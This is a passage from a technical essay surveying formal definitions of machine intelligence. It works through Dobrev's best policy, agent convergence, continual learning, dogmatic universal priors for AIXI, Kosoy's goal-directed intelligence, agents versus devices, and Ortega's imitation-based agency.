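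He also sketches a less greedy rule but doesn't use it in the definition. If two paths lead to the same state, the agent would prefer the one with more total reward, or the shorter one if the totals are equal. An agent with this rule would resign a lost game of chess.

### The best policy

Dobrev constructs the *best performing policy* in three steps.

1. He takes all worlds of complexity k, which are those that a Turing machine with k states can generate from k + 1 symbols and an initial text of at most k letters. There are finitely many.
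2. After each history, he keeps the worlds that would have produced that history given the agent's actions. He gives them equal weight and prefers the action with the highest average grade, assuming the best play afterwards.
3. He lets k tend to infinity and takes the limit of each number in these grades, or a midpoint if there is no limit. The best policy always chooses the action with the highest resulting grade.

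As in the 2018 test, simple worlds count for more.

The policy's main attraction is how it handles fatal errors, which are actions that permanently lower the success an agent can achieve. In 2018 Dobrev thought such errors harmless in a test, because each candidate lived many lives and a few disasters would hardly affect the average. In 2025 he argues that an agent following the best policy never makes them, because it always chooses an action that keeps the highest limit within reach. That is true if the agent knows its world, but in the two-door example above, any policy leads to a fatal error in one of the two environments. Dobrev accordingly promises only good average performance across worlds in his introduction.

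An agent can also keep the highest limit within reach without ever reaching it. Suppose the agent can accept a permanent contract at any step. If it accepts at step t, one in every t + 1 later steps is bad and the rest are good. Accepting at step 9 gives a success of 0.9, and accepting at step 99 gives 0.99. The agent earns nothing while it waits. No policy achieves maximum success in this world, because accepting one step later is always better and never accepting gives 0.

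Dobrev promises in his abstract to prove that one policy is the best, but his construction selects the policies that "achieve the maximum success", and no policy does so in this world. One could replace the maximum with the upper limit, which is 1 here. Waiting then always looks better than accepting, since a success closer to 1 remains available, so the agent waits forever and gets the worst result. Dobrev partly acknowledges this problem, noting that the best path remains open after each step but that the agent may never follow it. His example is his cat-and-mouse chess program. Preferring earlier rewards corrects that program, because all its wins are equally good, but doesn't help with the contract, where waiting improves the success.

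Dobrev says that the best policy is uncomputable because its definition contains uncomputable steps. This isn't quite a proof, since a definition that no program can follow may still pick out a computable strategy, as the example with Goldbach's conjecture showed. But no general method can find the best action, even in worlds the agent knows. Suppose one action earns 0 forever, while the other starts running a program p and earns 1 at every step until p halts and −1 at every step from then on. The second action has a success of 1 if p never halts and −1 if it does, so a method that always chose correctly would solve the halting problem.

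### AI as a policy close to the best

Dobrev criticises Hutter for identifying AI with the best policy, and asks only for a computable policy "sufficiently proximal" to it. To measure the distance between two policies, he compares their expected grades, a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …, using the sum

(a₀ − b₀) + ½·(a₁ − b₁) + ¼·(a₂ − b₂) + …

The first term of the sum is the difference in expected success, and the other terms are differences in expected rewards. Two policies are within ε of each other if every partial sum is between −ε and ε.

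Dobrev doesn't say how small ε has to be. Each difference is at most 2 and the weights add up to 2, so with a threshold above 4, every computable policy would count as AI. Any serious use of the definition needs a specific threshold, like the 0.7 in the 2018 definition.

The formula also doesn't do what Dobrev wants. He halves the weight at each place so that policies will be close if they behave alike for a long time. But success comes first in the list, has full weight and depends entirely on the endless future. Suppose two policies behave alike for a million steps in a known world, after which one always earns 1 and the other always earns −1. The first term alone is then 2. Rewards soon stop mattering, since all those after the tenth together add less than 0.002. Policies are therefore close if they have similar success in the long run and similar rewards in the first few steps, whatever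 happens in between, and no finite test can show that a program meets this definition.

Dobrev also describes a program that he believes meets it. The program first looks for the simplest worlds that fit its history, considering only those whose machines need at most 1,000·k steps to respond. It then examines every sequence of actions up to h steps ahead in those worlds and chooses an action whose grade is within 1/√h of the best. This tolerance is 0.1 when h = 100 and 0.01 when h = 10,000. He admits the program is far too slow to use.

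He claims that for any margin, the program comes within that margin of the best policy if h is large enough. He writes, "We cannot prove this statement", but he gives a reason to believe it. As the history grows, the complexity of the simplest worlds that fit it should either reach the complexity of the true world or increase without limit.

This reasoning has a gap. Suppose a certain button does nothing useful in the simplest worlds that fit the history, but brings a reward every time in the true world. The program has no reason to press the button, so its history never contradicts the simple worlds, and it never moves on to more complex ones. A larger h only makes it look further ahead in the wrong worlds. The best policy also takes the more complex worlds into account, so it may try the button. Whether such cases carry enough weight to refute the claim depends on the details of the machines,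 but Dobrev's argument doesn't exclude them. The title of his paper promises a program that satisfies the definition, but he hasn't shown that this one does.

### When an agent has stopped changing

To ask whether an agent will keep behaving as it did in training, we need to define what it means for an agent to stop changing. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions for agents with a finite number of internal states. These agents are like the finite-state strategies above, except that each state may assign probabilities to actions, and the next state may also depend on the agent's own action.

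Under the first definition, an agent's behaviour has converged once its *minimal size* reaches its final value. The minimal size at time t is the smallest number of states that would reproduce everything the agent might do from then on in its environment. This number can fall over time but never rises, and it can't go below 1, so it eventually settles.

GRIM has two states. If its opponent first defects in round 10, GRIM's minimal size is 2 until then and 1 afterwards, because from then on it will only defect. Tit for tat's minimal size stays at 2 against an opponent that keeps mixing cooperation and defection, so its behaviour has converged from the start although its actions keep changing. The definition covers every history that could occur, however unlikely. If GRIM's opponent defects with 1% probability in each round, GRIM will almost certainly end up defecting forever. But at any time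 there is some chance that the opponent hasn't defected yet, so the minimal size remains 2.

Suppose a player cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then defects forever, against an opponent who always cooperates. The player needs 1,001 states at the start, but only one after round 1,000. Someone who watched only the first 1,000 rounds would see no change and might conclude that one state was enough. The minimal number of states is therefore a precise way to describe what a finite test leaves open, but the test can't measure it.

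Every agent with finitely many states converges in this sense. Abel and colleagues observe that their framework covers every agent anyone had implemented, except those with access to random bits. But convergence can come too late to matter in practice, since an agent with a 100-bit counter can postpone its last change for 2^100 steps.

The second definition concerns performance, the agent's expected future score. An agent's *distortion* at time t is the largest difference in performance between any two moments from t onward when the agent is in the same internal state. Distortion also never rises, so it too has a limit. Suppose a player always defects, and its opponent cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then always defects. The player has only one state. With γ = 0.9, its performance is about 50 points at the start and 10 points after round 1,000, so its distortion starts at about 40 and falls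 to 0. Its behaviour converged long before its performance did. Performance can also converge first, for example if an agent changes its behaviour in a world where every action earns the same.

The result depends on how one scores future performance. Under a long-run average, the player who always defects has a performance of 1 at every moment and no distortion, since the 1,000 good rounds don't affect the average. An agent with zero distortion may still be learning. In an environment where the latest observation contains everything relevant about the environment's state, an agent that always remembers that observation has zero distortion from the start. Its score may still be rising, but only because learning changes its internal state.

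### Agents that never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues define continual learning relative to a chosen set of simpler strategies, called a *basis*. For a neural network, the basis could contain one strategy for each setting of the weights, and training would switch between them. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some history that could occur, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. A *continual learning agent* never reaches the basis, and a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

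Whether an agent is still learning depends on the basis. Suppose the basis contains only "always cooperate" and "always defect". Against an opponent who chooses at random, tit for tat switches between them forever, so it is a continual learning agent. If we add tit for tat to the basis, it no longer counts as one, because it has reached the basis before the first move. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, and argue that in practice a designer's available computing power and choice of network restrict which bases make sense.

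Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition with a simulation in which an agent earns less reward if it stops learning. The environment contains ten tasks with the same actions and observations, and at each step it switches to another task with probability 0.001, or once in 1,000 steps on average. The agent can't see which task is active. Two agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. One always moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, and the other makes smaller and smaller corrections until it stops learning. Both choose a random action 15% of the time. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned a higher average reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. The simulation doesn't test agents that trained on episodes of a fixed length and then ran for longer, so it is only indirect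 evidence about what happens after a training horizon.

Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent ever reaches the basis. Suppose a player alternates between cooperating and defecting while running a program p one step per round, and cooperates forever once p has halted. If the basis consists of the two constant strategies, this player reaches it if and only if p halts, so an algorithm that could always decide whether an agent reaches the basis would also solve the halting problem.

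If the agent and its environment are both deterministic and have finitely many states, the question is decidable. One can run them together until some combination of their states repeats, after which they repeat the same cycle forever. If the agent has j states and the environment has k, this happens within j·k + 1 rounds. For an agent with only 1,000 bits of memory and an environment with two states, that could be about 2^1,001 rounds.

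## Can a strategy's intelligence be scored without an arbitrary prior?

Universal intelligence and Dobrev's Global IQ both average a strategy's results over many possible worlds, so both depend on how much each world counts. The general Bayesian score of a strategy π is

Score(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

where μ runs over the environments, w(μ) is the prior weight of μ, and V(π, μ) is the value π achieves there. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. Universal intelligence is the case w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)). In this section, values are rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total.

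### How a change of prior reverses a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, both opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One plays GRIM and the other always cooperates. We divide payoffs by 5 to fit between 0 and 1, and set γ = 0.9. Always cooperating earns 0.6 against either opponent. Always defecting earns 1 against the cooperator, but only 0.28 against GRIM, because GRIM defects from the second round on.

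| Strategy | Value against GRIM | Value against the cooperator | Score if GRIM has weight 0.2 | Score if GRIM has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always defect | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.856 | 0.424 |

The ranking reverses when GRIM's weight passes 5/9. If GRIM's program is two bits longer than the cooperator's, its weight is a quarter of the cooperator's, and the defector ranks higher. On a machine with a built-in instruction for punishing defection, GRIM's program might be two bits shorter, and then the cooperator ranks higher. The definition of Kolmogorov complexity gives no reason to prefer either machine.

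The freedom to choose a universal machine does little harm in pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer after every guess, an agent sees only what follows the action it took, so it can hold a false belief about the other actions forever.

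### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter use this to build a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any strategy they choose. They start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, a computable strategy π and a small number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the agent's first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior combines the two:

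ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is still a universal prior, since every environment has a positive weight. But ν, which contains the threat, has far more weight than everything else. Leike and Hutter call the prior *dogmatic*.

With ε = 0.01, the prior favors ν over ξ by 100 to 1. Both predict the same observations while the agent follows π, so no evidence changes that ratio. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose π is "do nothing" and AIXI expects 0.05 from it. Even in a world where acting would earn 0.9, AIXI does nothing, and so never learns that departing from π goes unpunished.

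In another example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets one bit in three right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also gets one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The construction treats the mixture ξ as an environment itself, but some classes of environments don't contain their own mixtures. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to such classes. For each environment, it puts most of the weight on a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure from π.

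If the agent lives forever, the strategy π has to be computable, because otherwise no program could detect when the agent departs from π and punish it. If the agent lives for a fixed number of steps m, every deterministic strategy is computable because it can be written as a lookup table, so for each one there is a universal prior under which AIXI must follow it.

### What follows for universal intelligence

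AIXI has the highest possible score only if the examiner uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that, whatever prior the examiner uses, an AIXI with some other universal prior will score as close to the minimum as we like.

The examiner can also choose a prior that gives a particular AIXI a low score. Suppose this AIXI's first action is C, and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever after an opening C and a reward of 1 forever after any other opening. If the prior puts 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any strategy that opens with D scores at least 0.99. Every computable strategy, including "do nothing", comes within any chosen margin of the top score under some universal prior.

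Even with an agreed prior, a program can score highly without learning. It can use a lookup table of AIXI's action for every possible history of the early steps, provided that discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a table covering the first 459 steps scores within about 1% of the maximum, though it would be too large to fit in the universe.

Hutter also showed that no strategy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This property is defined without weights, but Leike and Hutter show that every strategy has it, so it doesn't single out AIXI. Suppose a strategy ρ did at least as well as a strategy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must act differently after some history. There is an environment that leads both to that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and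 0 forever otherwise. In that environment ρ does worse than π, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one history and one action.

A universal prior can also make every strategy equally good. For an agent that lives m steps and has two possible actions, Leike and Hutter use a machine whose programs each begin with m extra bits. At each step, one of these bits determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, and all strategies share the top score.

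Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, and their theorems do not show that an ordinary programming language would cause such problems. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the procedure does not settle on an answer.

A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from some reference machine. This rules out the action-swapping machine for long lives, since running the reference machine's programs on it takes m extra bits. It is less effective against dogma. With ε = 0.01, the translation takes 7 bits in one direction and, in the other, about as many bits as it takes to describe the reference machine, ε and the strategy π. "Do nothing" has a very short description, so the dogma most damaging in practice is among the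 hardest to exclude. The proposal also requires someone to choose the reference machine.

### Forced exploration

A commenter in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of these results, thinks that there is no correct prior and that the operators should instead begin with a learning phase in which they override the agent and make it try many different actions. Any reward after a single forced departure from π refutes the environment ν. The commenter expects all universal priors to agree after a sufficiently long learning phase.

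No fixed number of forced actions is enough for every prior, because an environment could punish only departures after step one million, and forced actions before then would not refute it. For a given prior, some number is enough, because the total weight of environments whose punishments start after step n tends to zero as n grows. Trying everything is also a poor policy in an environment where some errors are fatal.

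Exploration can also be part of the agent. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough that, in every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero. This holds whatever universal prior it uses, and AIXI lacks this property. Leike and Hutter doubt that the property is a good standard, because the shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap where no agent could get any reward therefore has no shortfall. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects will lose it a very large amount of reward.

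### Dobrev's claim that the language does not matter

Hutter conceded that his theory depends slightly on the choice of machine. Dobrev claims that his revised definition, a computable policy close enough to the best one, does not depend on the language used to describe the worlds. He considers this the more important of his two improvements to earlier definitions.

He writes the definition in three languages. The first describes deterministic worlds, the second adds randomness, and the third adds other agents, who may be friendly, hostile or random. He assumes that all three lead to the same definition, then asserts the same for every language. He proves neither claim, and he supposes that the general one cannot be proved, comparing it to Church's thesis.

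To show that the first two languages agree, Dobrev would also need to prove a statement about strings of zeros and ones. If ones occur with probability p, and the simplest Turing machine that prints the string continues it, the next digit should be a one with probability p. He cannot prove this either and suggests testing it by experiment. Taken literally, the statement fails for 010101…, where half the digits are ones but the simplest machine fully determines the next digit. It may hold on average over many strings, which his experiment would measure.

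The comparison with Church's thesis is weaker than it looks. That thesis is supported by proofs that very different models of computation define the same computable functions. Dobrev's claim requires more than this kind of equivalence, because his weights come from counting descriptions. Two languages can describe exactly the same worlds but differ greatly in how many descriptions they give some of them.

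A dogmatic language shows the difference. Suppose each description begins with a number from 1 to 100. After a 1, the rest describes a world just as in Dobrev's first language. After any other number, it describes the same world with one change: once the agent departs from a chosen computable strategy π, every later observation is "bad". The new language describes the same set of worlds as the old one. But in 99% of its descriptions, departing from π leads only to bad observations, so departing has an expected success of at most −0.98. The best policy in this language therefore follows π unless the expected success of following π is even lower. So without a restriction on the permitted languages, Dobrev's claim is false, and a restriction to natural languages would need the definition that Müller failed to find.

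In *Language for Description of Worlds*, Dobrev (2020) proposes a language that describes somewhat more than computable functions, and notes that a world containing an uncomputable agent is itself uncomputable. Such a language gives positive weight to worlds that the earlier languages exclude, which makes a score independent of the prior even harder to achieve.

Dobrev accepts that the language matters for efficiency. A program limited to deterministic models can describe the coin tosses it has seen so far, but its model will soon fail and it will have to search for another. A program whose models include dice avoids this.

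### Tests that sample programs

Anyone who builds a real test has to pick a universal machine. Shane Legg and Joel Veness did so in 2011, when they turned universal intelligence into a prototype test. They avoided computing K by generating random programs for a small universal machine and averaging the agent's results in the environments these programs produce. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a given program, so the sampling favours short programs. If results lie between 0 and 1, an average over 10,000 independent samples is usually within 0.01 of the true average. But the true average depends on the chosen machine, and the agents' ranking could change on another one.

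Leike and Hutter mention that Legg and Veness require the prior to be *symmetric*. A symmetric prior gives each environment the same weight as its twin, in which the rewards are inverted so that 1 becomes 0 and vice versa. The random agent then scores 1/2. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, provided the environments never end, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the twin. An agent that does nothing can therefore no longer score close to 1. Symmetry does not determine the relative weights of different pairs.

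Also in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave people and Q-learning the same interactive exercises, based on Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's proposed test, and the two did about equally well. Q-learning is a simple algorithm that cannot do most of what people can, so the result suggests that the exercises measured only a narrow part of intelligence. By 2014 Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had moved on to environments with several agents, as possible tests of social intelligence.

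### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that doesn't fix one prior in advance. A strategy scores highly if it is hard to match for some goal and some prior. She posted the proposal on a forum, with short arguments and conjectures instead of full proofs.

Asking only whether a strategy is optimal for some goal and some prior would be pointless. A dogmatic prior makes almost any strategy optimal, and so does a reward function that pays only for following it. Kosoy therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal and the prior. A strategy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every strategy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

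K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

K(π′) and K(U) are the Kolmogorov complexities of π′ and of the utility function, and ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far ζ is from ζ₀. To calculate it, we write both priors as mixtures of the same environments, take the logarithm of the ratio of ζ₀'s weight to ζ's for each environment, and average these logarithms using ζ₀'s weights. If the mixtures can be written in several ways, we use the smallest result.

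Suppose ζ is Solomonoff's prior, so the divergence is 0, and U takes 50 bits to describe. If no program shorter than 80 bits does as well as π, then g is at least 30.

Under this formula, a strategy π can't get a high score just because the reward function was contrived to fit it. Suppose U gives reward only while the agent does exactly what π would do. A short program can then recover π from U by checking which action U rewards at each step, so K(π) is at most K(U) plus a constant. Since π does as well as itself, the inequality must hold for π′ = π, so g is at most the same constant.

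Kosoy at first thought that program length alone could never work. "Search for the best strategy for U and ζ" is a short instruction, so the best strategy would never be much more complex than its goal and prior. She proposed a version that also counts running time and memory, both while preparing the strategy and while using it. She later withdrew the objection because the search has to compute with ζ, and Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. The version that counts time and memory remains an alternative.

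She calls a strategy *perfectly goal-directed* if g is infinite. She claims that such a strategy must be uncomputable in the version without time limits. This follows because if π had a program of n bits, the inequality for π′ = π would keep g at n or below. AIXI meets the condition, with Solomonoff's prior and ordinary reward as the goal, because no computable strategy reaches its score.

Kosoy also claims that changing the universal machine alters g by at most a constant, so the same strategies count as perfectly goal-directed whichever machine is used. For the two K terms, this is the standard result about Kolmogorov complexity. She gives no proof for the divergence, where the formula as written has a problem that can be shown with a list of 1,000 coin tosses.

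Suppose π plays the list and then cooperates forever, and one environment gives a reward of 1 at each step until the agent first departs from π, and 0 from then on. ζ gives this environment a weight of 1,023/1,024 and Solomonoff's prior the remaining 1/1,024, so the divergence is at most 10 bits, however long the list is. With γ = 0.999, an agent that departs from the list loses more than a third of the maximum utility and can gain at most 1/1,024. Every strategy that does as well as π must therefore contain the list, which takes about 1,000 bits. The utility function is simple, just the discounted sum of the rewards, so g is in the hundreds for a strategy that plays random moves.

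Swapping the two priors to get D_KL(ζ‖ζ₀) appears to fix this. The average would then use ζ's weights, and the penalty for this prior would be about 1,000 bits. The claim about machines would also be easier to prove, because changing the machine changes each weight in ζ₀ by at most a fixed factor.

She also conjectures that a random process is unlikely to produce a strategy with high g. Another of her conjectures was that a sufficiently intelligent strategy reveals its prior and utility function, to the extent that they affect its behaviour, but she later said that her formal version of this conjecture is probably false.

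### Agents and devices

Kosoy's measure assumes that the system has a goal worth looking for. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test of whether to describe a system as an agent at all. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we treat a system as an agent when its supposed goals help us predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. Saying that the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo "wants to win" describes the network much more briefly than listing its weights.

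They compare two mixtures. In the device mixture, each hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. In the agent mixture, each hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Each mixture starts with probability 1/2. After a series of actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture assign to those actions.

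Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 deterministic devices. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
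| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route counts as stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple device would rarely have got to it. Neither mixture predicts the random moves well, and they are classified as coming from a device only because there is no third option.

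The choice of hypotheses can decide the result. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The odds for this path favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents can change goals, but a device by about a trillion to 1 if they can't.

Replacing these small sets with universal priors still leaves an arbitrary choice. A universal prior over devices includes an interpreter that takes a goal and calculates what an agent would do. An agent's description as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of this interpreter, so the evidence for agency can never grow beyond a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a *speed prior*, which also penalises devices for long calculations. But agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the calculations used in planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent.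 They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal, but this factor of two is itself arbitrary. They accept that the answer depends on the observer, and call their definition of agency relative for that reason.

### Agency as inference over histories

Ortega's technical report *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (March 2026) gives up reward as the basis of agency. Its hypotheses are *generators*, programs that produce complete histories of actions and observations. The agent begins with a Solomonoff-style prior over generators. At each step it picks a generator at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that generator would produce next.

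Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI also predicts actions and observations together. Ortega adds a rule for learning from them: the agent's own actions are *interventions*, and only the world's responses count as evidence. After t steps, the weight of generator p is proportional to

w(p) · ν_p(o₁ | a₁) · ν_p(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · ν_p(oₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ)

where w(p) is its prior weight and ν_p gives its probabilities. The probabilities of the actions do not appear.

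Suppose there are two generators with equal weight. The cooperative one plays C with probability 0.9 and the hostile one plays C with probability 0.1. The agent happens to pick the cooperative generator and plays C. If the agent treated this move as evidence, the cooperative generator's weight would rise to 0.9 before the agent had observed any response. Under Ortega's rule, the weight stays at 0.5. The agent then receives an observation that has probability 0.2 under the cooperative generator and 0.8 under the hostile one. The cooperative generator's weight falls to 0.2, as it should. If the agent had also counted its own move as evidence, the weight would be about 0.69.

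Ortega defines the agent's target as a *counterfactual action*, the one the world would have produced in the agent's place. For example, when a pupil has watched a teacher solve several problems, the target for the pupil's next answer is what the teacher would have written. He proves that if the world sometimes shows such continuations and sometimes leaves them to the agent, the total divergence between the agent's actions and these targets is finite. If the targets are deterministic, the expected number of mistakes is also finite. The agent can learn to imitate any computable behaviour this way, including maximising reward.

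The prior still affects how quickly the agent learns, but a threat like the one in a dogmatic prior affects the agent less, because it does not choose actions by comparing their expected rewards and because demonstrations show it the results of actions it has not tried. Ortega's guarantee also measures something different from Υ. The demonstrations set the target, so an agent that learns to copy a weak chess player exactly fully meets the standard.
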